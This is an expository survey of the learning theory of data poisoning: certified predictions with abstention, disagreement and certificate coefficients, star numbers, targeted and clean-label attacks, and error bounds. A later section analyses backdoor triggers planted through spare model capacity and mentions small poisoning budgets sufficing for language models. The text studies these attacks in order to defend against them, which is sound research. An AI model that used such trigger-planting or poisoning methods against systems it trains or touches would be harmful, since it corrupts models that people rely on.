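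The radius depends on what "correct" means. If the learner must give the true label of the altered input, the best possible learner certifies exactly the agreement region of the classifiers that fit the training data. How far the attacker moved the input is then irrelevant, because in that region these classifiers all give the altered input its true label. If the learner must give the true label of the original input, all the points within the radius must lie in the agreement region and share one label, because the attacker could have started from any of them. No learner can do better, again because if two fitting classifiers disagree on any of these points, either could be the target function.

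In the ten-point example, the second requirement produces the same pattern as poisoning. If classifiers are allowed one sign change, all those that fit the data are positive up to 6, so the radius at 2.5 is 3.5. If they are allowed two sign changes, a fitting classifier can also be negative just below 1, and the radius shrinks to 1.5. If they are allowed three, the learner abstains.

Extra assumptions about the attacker can recover some certificates. Balcan and colleagues consider a case in which only people who would be refused a loan have a reason to alter their applications. A refusal inside the agreement region is then certain to be correct, however far an application can be altered, because an applicant who deserved approval would have left the application alone. An approval can still be certified only if the fitting classifiers agree throughout the surrounding region. These assumptions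 don't help with an input on which the fitting classifiers already disagree.

The 2023 results are encouraging for rigid classes. One theorem covers linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs from a family of distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. An attacker may move each input by up to η₁, and the user wants a radius of at least η₂ to remain. The share of inputs that meet this requirement is at least 1 − 2(η₁ + η₂), minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If both distances are 0.05, this lower bound is 80% minus that term.

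In the second setting, the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, but the target function stays the same. A certificate concerns a single input, so it remains valid wherever the input comes from. It can hold even if the two distributions have no inputs in common. Many earlier bounds become vacuous in that case because they depend on a distance between the distributions, which is then at its maximum.

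Allowing a second sign change can remove every certificate outside the range of the training data, even though the class with two changes still gave useful budgets inside it. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0.5 and 10.5, and the test inputs between 11 and 20. If the class allows one sign change, every classifier that fits the ten training points is negative from 7 onward, so the learner certifies every test input as negative. If the class allows two, a classifier that fits the points can turn positive again anywhere above 10, so the learner abstains on every test input.

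Balcan and colleagues measure this effect with a ratio. Consider all classifiers in the class that differ from the target function on at most a share r of the training distribution. Find the share of the test distribution on which these classifiers do not all agree, and divide it by r. The largest such ratio over all r above a chosen ε is the *disagreement coefficient* from the training distribution to the test distribution, written Θ. With on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² training examples, where v is the VC dimension, the learner's expected coverage of the test distribution is at least

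1 − Θε − δ.

Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 10.5 and the target function turns negative at 6.5. If classifiers can change sign only once, one that labels any test input positive must differ from the target function on at least 40% of the training distribution. Θ is therefore 1/0.4, or 2.5, and with ε and δ both at 1%, the bound guarantees coverage of at least 96.5%. If classifiers can change sign twice, one can match the target function on the whole training distribution and still turn positive before any given test input. The fitting classifiers disagree on the entire test distribution however small r is, so Θ is 1/ε and the bound falls below zero. The actual coverage is zero, because no amount of training data can determine the target function's sign above 10.5.

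## Which kind of flexibility decides whether a point can be certified?

The VC dimension alone does not decide which inputs a learner can certify, because two classes with the same VC dimension can behave in opposite ways. In the ten-point example, though, each extra sign change both removed certificates and raised the VC dimension, from 2 with one change to 4 with three.

Income cutoffs have VC dimension 1, and with enough records the learner can certify every applicant whose income isn't very close to the true cutoff. Another class contains the all-negative classifier and, for every possible input, a *singleton*, a classifier that is positive at that input and nowhere else. This class also has VC dimension 1, because none of its classifiers is positive at two different inputs. If the target function is all-negative, every training label is negative, and for any input x outside the training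 set, the singleton at x fits all of these labels but labels x positive. The learner therefore has to abstain on every unseen input, however many examples it collects, just as it would with the class of all functions.

This class is hard only for a learner that must be certain, since a learner that always answers "negative" would make no mistakes here. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses the same structure, a default pattern with many possible exceptions at single points, for a learner that receives a penalty for wrong answers and a smaller one for abstaining. With enough possible exceptions, being able to abstain reduces the unavoidable penalty by less than a factor of two, because in the hardest case the penalty for answering with the default is no larger than the penalty for abstaining.

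A high VC dimension, however, does not always prevent certification. Suppose a bank knows that the correct rule refuses everyone outside a list of 100 named customers, and its hypothesis class includes every way of approving or refusing those 100. The VC dimension is 100, but all the classifiers agree about everyone else, so the learner can certify those refusals for any poisoning budget without seeing any data.

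The VC dimension counts how many labellings a class can produce. A certificate at x depends on how many other labels a classifier has to change in order to change the label of x. That number depends on the target function as well as the class. If the target is the singleton at some point p, and p appears k times in the training set with its positive label, then any classifier in the class that mislabels any input makes at least k mistakes on the training set. The learner can then certify every input for a budget of k − 1, whereas it could certify nothing with the same class when the target was all-negative.

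### How far a wrong classifier must be from the target

Blum and colleagues turned this idea into a number, the *certificate coefficient* of an input x. Consider every classifier in the class that mislabels x, and for each one find the probability that it disagrees with the target function on a random training input. The certificate coefficient is the smallest of these probabilities, or the limit they approach if none is smallest:

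ε_x = inf { P[h(z) ≠ h\*(z)] : h is in the class and h(x) ≠ h\*(x) },

where h\* is the target function and z is a random input.

Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 10.5 and the target turns from positive to negative at 6.5. If classifiers can change sign only once, the best one that labels 2.5 negative switches just before 2.5. It disagrees with the target between 2.5 and 6.5, so ε_x is 40%. With two changes, a classifier can be negative up to 2.5 and match the target afterwards, which lowers ε_x to 20%. With three, it can be negative on an arbitrarily narrow interval around 2.5, and ε_x is zero. On the ten training points, classifiers in these three classes had to make at least 4, 2 and 0 mistakes, respectively, to label 2.5 negative.

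The coefficient largely determines how much data the learner needs. Let v be the VC dimension, b the corruption budget and δ the acceptable probability of failure. Blum and colleagues prove that a clean random sample with on the order of

(b + v ln(1/ε_x) + ln(1/δ)) / ε_x

examples is enough to certify x for budget b with probability at least 1 − δ. If an attacker then replaces b of the examples, the learner needs 2b in place of b to keep the certificate, for the same reason that the radius of the reliable region is 2η. The VC dimension still appears in the formula, but a tiny ε_x makes the required sample enormous even when v is 1.

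The proof is short for a class of N classifiers. Take one that mislabels x. It disagrees with the target on at least a share ε_x of inputs, so we expect it to make at least ε_x·m mistakes on m random examples. By the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a random count strays from its average, it makes no more than half that many with probability at most exp(−ε_x·m/8). At most N classifiers mislabel x, so the probability that any of them does so well is at most N·exp(−ε_x·m/8), which is no more than δ once

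m ≥ 8 ln(N/δ) / ε_x.

If m is also at least 2b/ε_x, half the expected number of mistakes is at least b. Every classifier that mislabels x then makes more than b mistakes, which is the condition for the certificate. With 1,000 classifiers, δ = 5% and ε_x = 10%, 793 examples are enough for any budget up to 39. If ε_x is 1%, the learner needs ten times as many.

For infinite classes, Blum and colleagues compare the sample of m points with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Classifiers that agree on all 2m points then count as one, and a class of VC dimension v can label these points in at most (2em/v)^v ways, where e is about 2.718.

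They also show that no general formula can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. With v equal to 1, one example of the hardest case for the logarithmic term is the class of singletons on 1,001 points, this time without the all-negative classifier. The target is positive at x, and the training inputs are drawn evenly from the other 1,000 points. The learner can't certify x until it has seen all 1,000 with negative labels, because any unseen one could be the positive point. Here ε_x is 1/1,000, but a random sample needs about 7,500 draws on average to include all 1,000 points, because the last few take so long to turn up.

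If the class can alter the target at x alone and x has probability zero, then ε_x is zero and no amount of data is enough to certify x. If x has positive probability, ε_x is at least that probability, because every classifier considered is wrong at x. For the all-negative target among singletons, ε_x equals the probability of x. In that case the learner can certify x only by drawing x itself, so a bank with a billion equally likely kinds of applicant would need on the order of a billion records or more to certify any particular kind.

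A coefficient above zero can still be too small to be useful. Blum and colleagues give an example with linear classifiers, also called *halfspaces*. The inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the target labels the whole ball positive, and x lies halfway between the centre and the surface. A wrong halfspace can pass through x and cut off a cap of the ball. The cap's share of the ball is ε_x, which is 20% in two dimensions, 4% in ten, 0.8% in 20 and 0.007% in 50. It falls exponentially in d, although the VC dimension of halfspaces is only d + 1. In 50 dimensions, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain no example from the cap, and the learner would have to abstain on x even though it lies well inside the data.

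### How many inputs are close to the boundary

The certificate coefficient describes one input, but someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know what share of inputs it can certify. The *disagreement coefficient* θ, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, gives a lower bound on that share. It is the special case of Θ in which the training and test inputs come from the same distribution. For any r above a chosen minimum, the classifiers that differ from the target on at most a share r of inputs all agree with each other on at least a share 1 − θr.

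The optimal learner keeps its certificates in the agreement region of radius 2η + ε, where η is the attacker's share of the data and ε allows for sampling error. The share of inputs it can certify is therefore at least

1 − θ(2η + ε).

This example again uses evenly spread inputs, with η = 1% and ε = 0.1%. If classifiers can change sign once, one within r of the target can place the sign change up to r to either side of the target's. Together, these classifiers disagree on a share 2r of the inputs, so θ is 2 and the learner can certify at least 95.8%. With two changes, a classifier can instead be wrong at either end of the range, which doubles θ to 4 and lowers the guaranteed share to 91.6%. With three, the classifiers within r of the target disagree about every input however small r is, and the guaranteed share falls to zero.

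The disagreement coefficient also links the two ways of measuring difficulty. Blum and colleagues note that inputs whose certificate coefficient is at least ε make up at least a fraction 1 − θε of all inputs. One sample can certify all of these inputs at once, and its size is of the same order as the sample needed for one input with ε_x = ε. For the class with one sign change, a sample large enough for ε = 1% would certify at least 98% of inputs.

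### Linear separators in many dimensions

For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the centre of a ball, with inputs spread evenly over the ball, θ is at most π√d. Balcan and colleagues conclude that the learner can certify a share of at least

1 − π√d(2η + ε).

With η = 1% and ε = 0.1%, this guarantees just over 80% in nine dimensions but only about 34% in 100 dimensions, and the guarantee reaches zero near 230 dimensions.

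The learner can still certify some inputs at that point, even though the bound vanishes. We can calculate the agreement region exactly here. Two classifiers whose boundaries pass through the centre and meet at an angle of α degrees disagree on a share α/180 of the ball, so the boundary of a classifier within 2.1% of the target can tilt up to 3.8 degrees from the target's. The learner can certify an input if the line from the centre to that input makes an angle of more than 3.8 degrees with the target's boundary. The table compares the bound with the true size of the agreement region.

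| Dimension | Share guaranteed by the bound | Share in the agreement region |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 93% |
| 9 | 80% | 86% |
| 100 | 34% | 51% |
| 230 | 0% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 4% |

At 230 dimensions the learner can still certify almost a third of inputs. By 1,000 dimensions it can certify almost none, and no other learner that is always reliable can do much better, because the agreement region of radius 2η − ε limits all such learners. Coverage falls because most points in a high-dimensional ball lie within a few degrees of any given boundary through the centre. To keep the same coverage when the number of features quadruples, the user has to halve the share of poisoned data the guarantee allows for.

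This decline is much slower than the exponential one in the halfspace example, although the inputs fill the same kind of ball. A boundary through the centre can't cut off a small cap. To mislabel a point 45 degrees from the target's boundary, such a boundary has to tilt by 45 degrees and mislabel a quarter of the ball, in any number of dimensions. Allowing the boundary to move away from the centre adds only 1 to the VC dimension, but it makes ε_x exponentially small when the target labels the whole ball positive.

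Gupta and colleagues showed that computing certificates for linear classifiers is NP-complete in general. Balcan and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the data follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, such as the standard Gaussian or a suitably rescaled uniform distribution over a ball. They also weaken the attacker, who controls each example with probability η but can't choose which ones. Under these assumptions, their algorithm runs in polynomial time.

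The algorithm first uses an existing method, by Awasthi, Balcan and Long, to find a classifier with error at most a constant times η despite the poison. For these distributions, a classifier with small error has a boundary at a small angle to the target's, so the target's boundary must lie within an angle of order η of the one found. Tilting a boundary by a small angle moves it, at a point x, by at most about that angle times the distance of x from the centre. The algorithm therefore certifies x if x isn't unusually far from the centre and is farther from the boundary than any such tilt could move it. It only has to measure these two distances, rather than search the class for a rival classifier.

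The share of inputs it leaves uncertified is of order √d·η, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the distribution. This nearly matches what is possible against such an attacker, since Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can expect to certify much more than the agreement region of radius η/(1 − η). This is again because an attacker can make two classifiers fit the training data equally well. If a rival classifier differs from the target on a share r of inputs, about r(1 − η) of the training examples are clean and contradict it. The attacker can cancel them with an equal number of false examples as long as r(1 − η) ≤ η, or equivalently r ≤ η/(1 − η). With η = 1%, this radius is about 1.01%.

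This algorithm is faster than the optimal learner, but its certificates rely on more than the assumptions about the hypothesis class and the budget. They can also be false if the distribution doesn't have the assumed shape or if the random draw of the data is unlucky.

### A measure that holds for every distribution

The disagreement coefficient θ depends on the distribution and the target, neither of which the designer fully knows. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) finds the largest value it can take for a given class. The paper studies learners that choose which labels to request. These learners can skip any input on which the remaining classifiers agree, so they need few labels when θ is small. Balcan and colleagues apply the same idea under poisoning, with a learner that requests a label only when the classifiers still within the mistake budget disagree. It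 can guarantee the same reliable region as the optimal learner that sees every label. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs about θηm + θv labels out of m. This can be far fewer than m when η is tiny, but an attacker who can predict the requests can falsify the first ηm labels it requests.

Hanneke and Yang's measure is the *star number*. A set of points forms a star if the class contains a central classifier and, for each point, another classifier that differs from the central one at that point and at no other point in the set. The star number s is the size of the largest star, or infinity if stars can be arbitrarily large. The largest disagreement coefficient for a minimum radius ε, over all distributions and targets, is exactly the smaller of s and 1/ε.

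θ can be as large as s, for example when the centre is the target and the s points are equally likely. Each classifier that changes one label is then wrong on 1/s of the inputs, but together these classifiers disagree with the target at every point, so the ratio is s. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) uses the same relation to derive label bounds for learning from several distributions at once.

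A finite star number is a strong property, because a learner can then certify at least 1 − s(2η + ε) of inputs whatever the distribution. But few classes have one. Here are some values:

| Class | VC dimension | Star number |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs on a line | 1 | 2 |
| At most one sign change, in either direction | 2 | 2 |
| Singletons and the all-negative classifier, on n points | 1 | n |
| Intervals on a line (positive inside, negative outside) | 2 | infinite |
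| Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions | dimension + 1 | infinite |

The star number is never smaller than the VC dimension, because a class that can label a set of points in every possible way can also change one label at a time. But there is no limit to how much larger it can be. An interval can shrink until it contains a single training point, so intervals can isolate any one point, just as singletons do. Linear classifiers can do the same when the points lie on a circle, because a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest.

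Certificates can still be possible when the star number is infinite. If the inputs fill a disk evenly and the boundaries pass through its centre, θ is less than 4.5. But if 100 equally likely points lie evenly on a circle and the target labels them all positive, θ is 100 and the learner can certify only points it has already seen. The target can matter as much as the distribution. A class with two sign changes has an infinite star number because it contains all the intervals, but θ was only 4 for the target that turned negative at 6.5. If the target is all positive, the same class can label any single input negative and the rest positive, so the learner can't certify any unseen input. The star number can therefore show that a class is safe, but classes that fail this test would often work well on the actual data. A more precise answer requires θ for the distribution in question, which may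 take a separate analysis for each class. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives the first such analysis for decision trees.

A designer can also lower the star number by removing the classifiers that make isolated exceptions. Hanneke and Yang show that intervals of width at least w on inputs between 0 and 1 have a star number between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. A minimum width of 0.1 lowers the star number from infinity to between 20 and 22, while the VC dimension remains 2. With η = 0.1% and negligible sampling error, a star number of 22 guarantees coverage of at least 95.6% for any distribution.

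*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) restricts a class by smoothness instead, but doesn't consider poisoned data. Its classifiers score each possible label, and the scores can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. Each labelled example therefore limits the scores of nearby inputs. The method predicts a label only where these limits rule out every other label, so it abstains far from any labelled example. As with a minimum width, the guarantee fails if the true rule has a sharper exception than the class allows.

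### How short can a proof be?

A class can make it easy to certify an input but hard to explain the certificate, or the reverse. The length of the explanation depends on the *hollow star number*. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) defines this number in its study of learners that must output a classifier from the class. A hollow star is a set of labelled points that no classifier in the class fits, although changing any one label gives a set that some classifier in the class does fit. The hollow star number k is the size of the largest such set. In an ordinary star, some classifier in the class fits the original labels too.

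Blum and colleagues prove that if the data determine the label of x and no example is false, some set of at most k − 1 examples proves that label. Suppose a shortest proof shows that x is positive. If we add x to it with a negative label, no classifier in the class fits the enlarged set. But if we leave out any one example of the proof, some classifier fits the rest and labels x negative, because otherwise the remaining examples would be a shorter proof. That classifier must get the omitted example wrong, so it fits the enlarged set once we change that example's label. The enlarged set is therefore a hollow star, so it has at most k points.

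For linear classifiers in d dimensions, k is d + 2, so a proof never needs more than d + 1 examples. In the plane, an applicant surrounded by approved applicants always lies in a triangle formed by three of them, so a bank could show those three records to justify its approval. But the same class has an infinite star number, so for some distributions such proofs almost never exist. Bousquet and colleagues point out that finite hollow star numbers are far more common than finite star numbers.

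The singletons separate the two questions even more sharply. On n points without the all-negative classifier, k is n, and proving that the last point is positive takes negative examples at all n − 1 others. Adding the all-negative classifier lowers k to 2, so one example is enough for any proof. If the target is the singleton at p, the positive example at p proves that every other point is negative. But if the target is all-negative, the only proof of a point's label is an example of that same point.

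A proof needs more examples when some of them may be false. If the attacker can corrupt b examples, the learner can look for b + 1 separate proofs made only of true examples and combine them. A classifier that makes at most b mistakes on the combined set makes none on at least one of the proofs, so it must label x correctly. Blum and colleagues use this argument to show that, if a clean random sample has any chance of determining the label of x, a large enough sample will contain a proof with at most (b + 1)(k − 1) examples. With at most one sign change, k is 3, so b = 3 gives eight examples, as in the ten-point example. In an arbitrary dataset, the shortest proof may be longer. For linear classifiers, the known upper limit on its size grows much faster with b than the known lower limit, and Blum and colleagues leave the gap as an open problem.

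A proof that uses few examples may still take an enormous amount of data to find. In the halfspace example with the ball, the learner could discard every example more than half a unit from x. The remaining examples surround x evenly, so a boundary through x gets half of them wrong, and the certificate coefficient rises to 1/2. On the order of b + d of these examples are enough for a proof. But the learner keeps only one example in 2^d, or about one in a million in 20 dimensions. It also has to know which region to keep. Whether a general method could find good regions without knowing the distribution is another open problem.

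## How much protection must any learner lose as capacity grows?

A reliable learner abstains whenever its class leaves two answers possible, so the losses described so far might arise only because it must be certain. Hanneke and colleagues also consider a learner that must answer every input and may sometimes be wrong. They define its error under targeted attack as the probability, over a random clean training set and a random test point, that an attacker who knows the test point can cause a wrong answer by replacing a share η of the training examples.

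They proved that the lowest achievable error is of order dη, where d now stands for the VC dimension of the class. If the class contains the target function and there are at least 1/η examples, some learner has error of at most 42dη on every distribution. For any class with at least three classifiers, there is a distribution on which every learner has error of at least dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller.

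Abstention explains part of the loss. With the singletons and an all-negative target, a reliable learner could not certify any unseen input. That class has VC dimension 1, so a learner that always answers can keep its error at or below 42η, or 4.2% when η is 0.1%, though it will miss some rare exceptions. But no learner can remove the factor d.

### Rare points that the attacker can rewrite

The proof of the lower bound starts with d points that the class can label in every possible way. All but one each have probability η/2, and the last has the remaining probability. A separate coin toss decides each point's label. The labels are realizable however the coins land, because the class contains every labelling of these points.

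Suppose d is 11, η is 1%, and there are 10,000 training examples. Each of the ten rare points has probability 0.5%, so it appears about 50 times. Without an attacker, the learner can make almost no mistakes just by remembering the labels it has seen. But the attacker can change 100 examples, which is enough to relabel every copy of any one rare point. The labels of the other points give no information about the correct label, because each point's label came from a separate coin toss.

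Whatever the true label of the rare point, the attacker can produce a training set that labels every copy of it positive or one that labels every copy negative. If the learner gives the same answer in both cases, it is wrong half the time. If it gives different answers, the attacker picks the training set that leads to the wrong answer. The test point is rare with probability 5%, so every learner has an error of at least about 2.5%. The general bound is weaker, partly because it allows for the chance that a rare point appears too often for the attacker to rewrite every copy.

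### When the guarantee is no better than a coin flip

The attacker only has to relabel half of the copies, as in the ten-point example, because the learner then sees the same evidence for both labels. With enough data, the attacker can do this to any point whose probability is below 2η. If d is larger than 1/(2η), we can spread the inputs evenly over just enough freely labelled points to make all of them vulnerable, and then no learner can do better than a coin flip.

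| Corrupted share η | Largest d for which 42dη is below 50% | Value of d above which some distribution forces 50% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 119 | 5,000 |

Linear classifiers with 50 features have VC dimension 51, so if an attacker controls 1% of the data, there is a distribution on which no learner can use this class to any advantage. The best possible error is uncertain between the two columns because Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constants. These are worst cases, and error on real data may be much lower.

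### Why more data doesn't help

The learner that achieves 42dη splits the n training examples into about 7ηn blocks, trains a classifier on each block and takes a majority vote. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.1%, it trains 700 classifiers on about 143 examples each. The attacker can replace 100 examples, which affects at most 100 of the classifiers.

On clean data, each voter has an expected error of at most 7dη, so the probability that a sixth or more of the voters are wrong about the test point is at most six times that, or 42dη. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth are wrong before the attack, and the attacker can corrupt at most another sixth, so the majority is still right.

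More data adds voters, but each one still trains on only about 1/(7η) examples, so this bound stays the same. If the corrupted share shrinks as the dataset grows, each voter can train on a larger block. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) shows that the error can then tend to zero for every class that is learnable without an attacker. In the simplest version of the method, the learner splits n examples into √(bn) blocks, where b is the number of examples the attacker can corrupt. With a million examples, 1,000 of them corruptible, each block has about 32 examples and the attacker can reach 3.2% of the blocks. With 100 million examples, 10,000 of them corruptible, each block has 100 examples and the attacker can reach only 1% of the blocks. The size of the majority also gives a stability certificate, because the attacker has to change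 at least one example for every vote that flips.

If the corrupted share stays constant, protection can fail even for linear classifiers with three features. Gao and colleagues place the inputs evenly on the two rims of a drum, with positive labels on the top rim and negative labels on the bottom. The classifiers are planes through the drum's centre. To attack a point on the top rim, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the bottom rim. A tilted plane fits the new labels perfectly, so the poisoned data look like clean data labelled by a different linear classifier. A learner that would learn that classifier from clean data therefore mislabels the point. The attacker can do this to any point on either rim, so the error under targeted attack approaches 100%, however small that share is.

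This result applies only to learners whose error on clean data tends to zero, so it is compatible with the bound of 42dη. The voting learner resists the attack because about nine in ten voters are trained on no example from either arc. But for the same reason it would also miss a real exception of that size, so its protection reduces its accuracy on rare but genuine cases.

For some distributions, allowing errors makes little difference. Gao and colleagues show that when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the boundaries pass through its centre, the error can tend to zero if and only if η times the square root of the number of features tends to zero. The share of inputs that a reliable learner leaves uncertified is of the same order, so abstention does not explain the loss of protection here.

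### When no classifier is perfect

Realizability fails if, for example, two applicants with identical files deserve different decisions. Hanneke and colleagues reduce this case to a coin of unknown bias. The learner sees n tosses and predicts the next one, whose result the attacker already knows.

Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so an attacker who can change 150 tosses, or 1.5%, can nearly always put either side ahead. This makes the learner wrong nearly every time instead of half the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner there is a distribution on which an attacker can force at least about twice the best classifier's error.

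A randomized learner can do better. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that the lowest excess error such a learner can achieve (error above that of the best classifier in the class) is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

The coin example shows where the square root comes from. Let η be 1%, and suppose the learner predicts heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0 when 40% of the tosses are heads to 1 when 60% are. Changing 1% of the tosses moves this probability by at most 5 percentage points. Hedging adds at most another 2.5 points of error, so with enough tosses the excess error is at most about 7.5%. A narrower range would reduce the error from hedging but give the attacker more influence. The best compromise is a width of order √η. With d separate coins, the attacker can concentrate all the changes on the one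 that matters, which replaces η by dη.

For a general class, Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner that picks a classifier at random, favouring those with fewer training errors, so a few false examples barely change each classifier's chance of being picked. They also show how to adapt such a learner so that its guarantee holds even if the attacker sees its random choices in advance.

The square root makes a large difference when dη is small. If d is 100 and η is 0.01%, then dη is 1% but √(dη) is 10%. With d still at 100, √(dη) falls to 1% only if the corrupted share η is one in a million.

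### Attacks that use only correct labels

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can add any number of examples but must label them all correctly. This attacker can't hurt a reliable learner, because correctly labeled examples never contradict the target function and can only enlarge the agreement region. A learner that also answers outside that region may be vulnerable.

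A learner's vulnerability depends on how it chooses among the classifiers that fit the data. Suppose the classifiers are intervals on a line, and the target is negative everywhere. A learner that predicts the longest positive interval consistent with the data can be wrong on every new point, because the attacker can fill the other gaps with negative examples until the gap around the test point is the longest. A learner that predicts the shortest consistent interval answers "negative" everywhere and is always right. A reliable learner would have to abstain on every unseen point, so answering is clearly better for this class.

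For linear classifiers with two or more features, no choice works for every distribution. In one example, the inputs lie on a sphere, the target labels a round cap positive, and all the training inputs lie on the cap's rim. To attack a point x on the rim, the attacker adds points from a second circle of the same size that touches the rim only at x. These points lie outside the cap, so their correct label is negative. The learner now sees a positive circle and a negative circle, and can't tell whether the first is the rim of a positive cap or the second is the rim of a negative cap. The two cases are equally likely and give x different labels, so the learner is wrong half the time.

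Linear classes become learnable again if there is a margin, a gap between the boundary and the nearest data. (A margin can also serve as a complexity measure.) Suppose that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and that positive and negative inputs are at least γ apart, including any that the attacker adds. The learner covers the ball with small balls of diameter γ, each of which can contain only one label, and gives a new input the label of any example in the same small ball. With p features, it needs at most (2/γ)^p small balls, and

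m = (2/γ)^p · (p ln(2/γ) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough to keep the share of attackable inputs below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With γ = 1/8, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 219,000 examples for two features but more than 10^15 for ten.

A better algorithm may need far fewer examples, but Blum and colleagues prove that the number must still grow exponentially with the number of features. For the same γ and ε, their lower bound is about 1,300 examples for 1,000 features, 3 million for 2,000 and 8 billion for 3,000. Without an attacker, the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of features.

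If the attacker can add at most t correctly labeled examples, any class of VC dimension d can be learned to error ε with on the order of dt/ε training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Some classes need that many. The error is then about d times the attacker's share of the data, even though every label is correct.

### Room to memorize a trigger

The VC dimension measures all of a class's flexibility, including what it needs to represent the target function. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, measure only the flexibility beyond that. Their *memorization capacity* is the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the class can give arbitrary labels, one label per set, while still matching the target on ordinary data with probability one. Memorization capacity is never larger than the VC dimension.

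Manoj and Blum apply memorization capacity to backdoor attacks on a learner that fits its training data perfectly. The attacker adds a trigger to some ordinary inputs and gives them the wrong label. They prove that a successful attack exists exactly when the memorization capacity is at least 1 for the sets of inputs that the available triggers can produce. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k different triggers at once.

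Suppose a linear spam filter has a feature for each of 1,000 words, but real messages use only 900 of them. The memorization capacity is then at least 100, because the filter can give any weight to an unused word without changing its answer on a real message. The attacker can use one of these words as a trigger. If the data fill a solid convex region of the whole space, and the boundary passes through the origin, the capacity is zero. For classifiers on a line that may change sign c times when the target needs s changes, the capacity is at least (c − s)/2, rounded down. In the ten-point example, two extra sign changes give a capacity of at least 1, and they were enough to remove every certificate at new inputs.

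When a class can memorize a trigger, a classifier can mislabel a triggered input without making any mistake on ordinary data. The input's certificate coefficient is therefore zero, and a reliable learner would abstain on it. For a learner that always answers, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate but not on the amount of clean data. This agrees with the language-model experiments in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although those models do not fit their training data perfectly.

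Gao and colleagues also found signs of this trade-off in experiments with targeted poisoning. Models with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable than simpler ones. The researchers suggest that poisoning can more easily cause an error on a single input when a model memorizes its data. Dropout and L2 regularization, two common ways of discouraging memorization, did not help.

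### How many examples does the task need?

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a given input accurately, no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For a task that needs 1,000 clean examples, the limit would be roughly 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000.

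If two possible rules differ on only 1% of applicants, a learner needs about 100 examples before it is likely to see an applicant who reveals which rule is true. An attacker can make data from one rule look like data from the other by changing only about 1% of the file. When the rules differ on fewer applicants, the learner needs more examples to tell them apart, and the attacker can hide the difference by changing a smaller share of the file.

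Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three kinds of task. In one, every input has its own unrelated label, so the learner can only memorize. With M equally likely inputs, it needs on the order of M examples, and poisoning a share of order 1/M is enough to defeat it. The other two tasks are matching groups of inputs to their class names and separating classes with Gaussian distributions. The proofs exclude learners that ignore the data, because such a learner may happen to be right and no attack can change its answers.

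In this account, a flexible class is harmful only if it increases the amount of data the learner needs. Wang and colleagues tested the connection with Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that also trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. They trained the models on altered copies of the images as well as the originals. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the models then reached the same accuracy with half as much data, and the vote could withstand roughly twice as many poisoned examples. On a collection of traffic signs, the models needed only a quarter to a third as much data, and the vote could withstand more than three times as many poisoned examples. These were stability certificates, so they don't show that the predictions were correct.

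### Counting errors over a long sequence

A learner may also be allowed to answer most inputs and abstain on suspicious ones. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) studies this for T inputs that arrive one at a time. Some are random draws from an unknown distribution, and an attacker chooses the others. The learner isn't told which are which, but it receives the correct label after each round. Every wrong answer counts against it, while an abstention counts only if the input was a random draw.

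According to two other 2026 papers that Montasser cites, some classes of VC dimension 1 force any learner to make on the order of √T errors or √T unnecessary abstentions on T inputs, even when the target belongs to the class. For a million inputs, that is about 1,000. Blum and colleagues had shown that every class of VC dimension 1 is learnable even if unlimited correctly labeled examples are added to the training set, but their test inputs still came from the original distribution.

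Montasser's algorithm uses pairs of rules, called brackets, in which the second rule is positive wherever the first is. A bracket answers where its two rules agree and abstains elsewhere. The algorithm builds a set of brackets such that every classifier in the class lies between the two rules of some bracket, and the rules in each bracket agree on all the inputs seen so far. A bracket can then make a mistake only where the classifier between its rules does. In each round the algorithm picks a bracket at random and reduces the weight of brackets that have been wrong.

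This gives guarantees for linear classifiers and for neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. If the target belongs to the class, the learner can keep both its errors and its unnecessary abstentions to order √T, apart from factors that depend on the class and on log T. If the labels are arbitrary, it can keep its abstentions to order T^(2/3), and also the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best classifier.

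The class-dependent factors are large. For a network with ten hidden units and twenty inputs, ignoring unknown constants, the bounds of order √T allow more than a million errors and more than a million abstentions in a million rounds, so they are vacuous at that length. At a billion rounds, they allow errors on about 17% of inputs and unnecessary abstentions on about 0.5%. The guarantee also limits only the expected totals, so a user who receives one answer can't tell whether it is among the errors.

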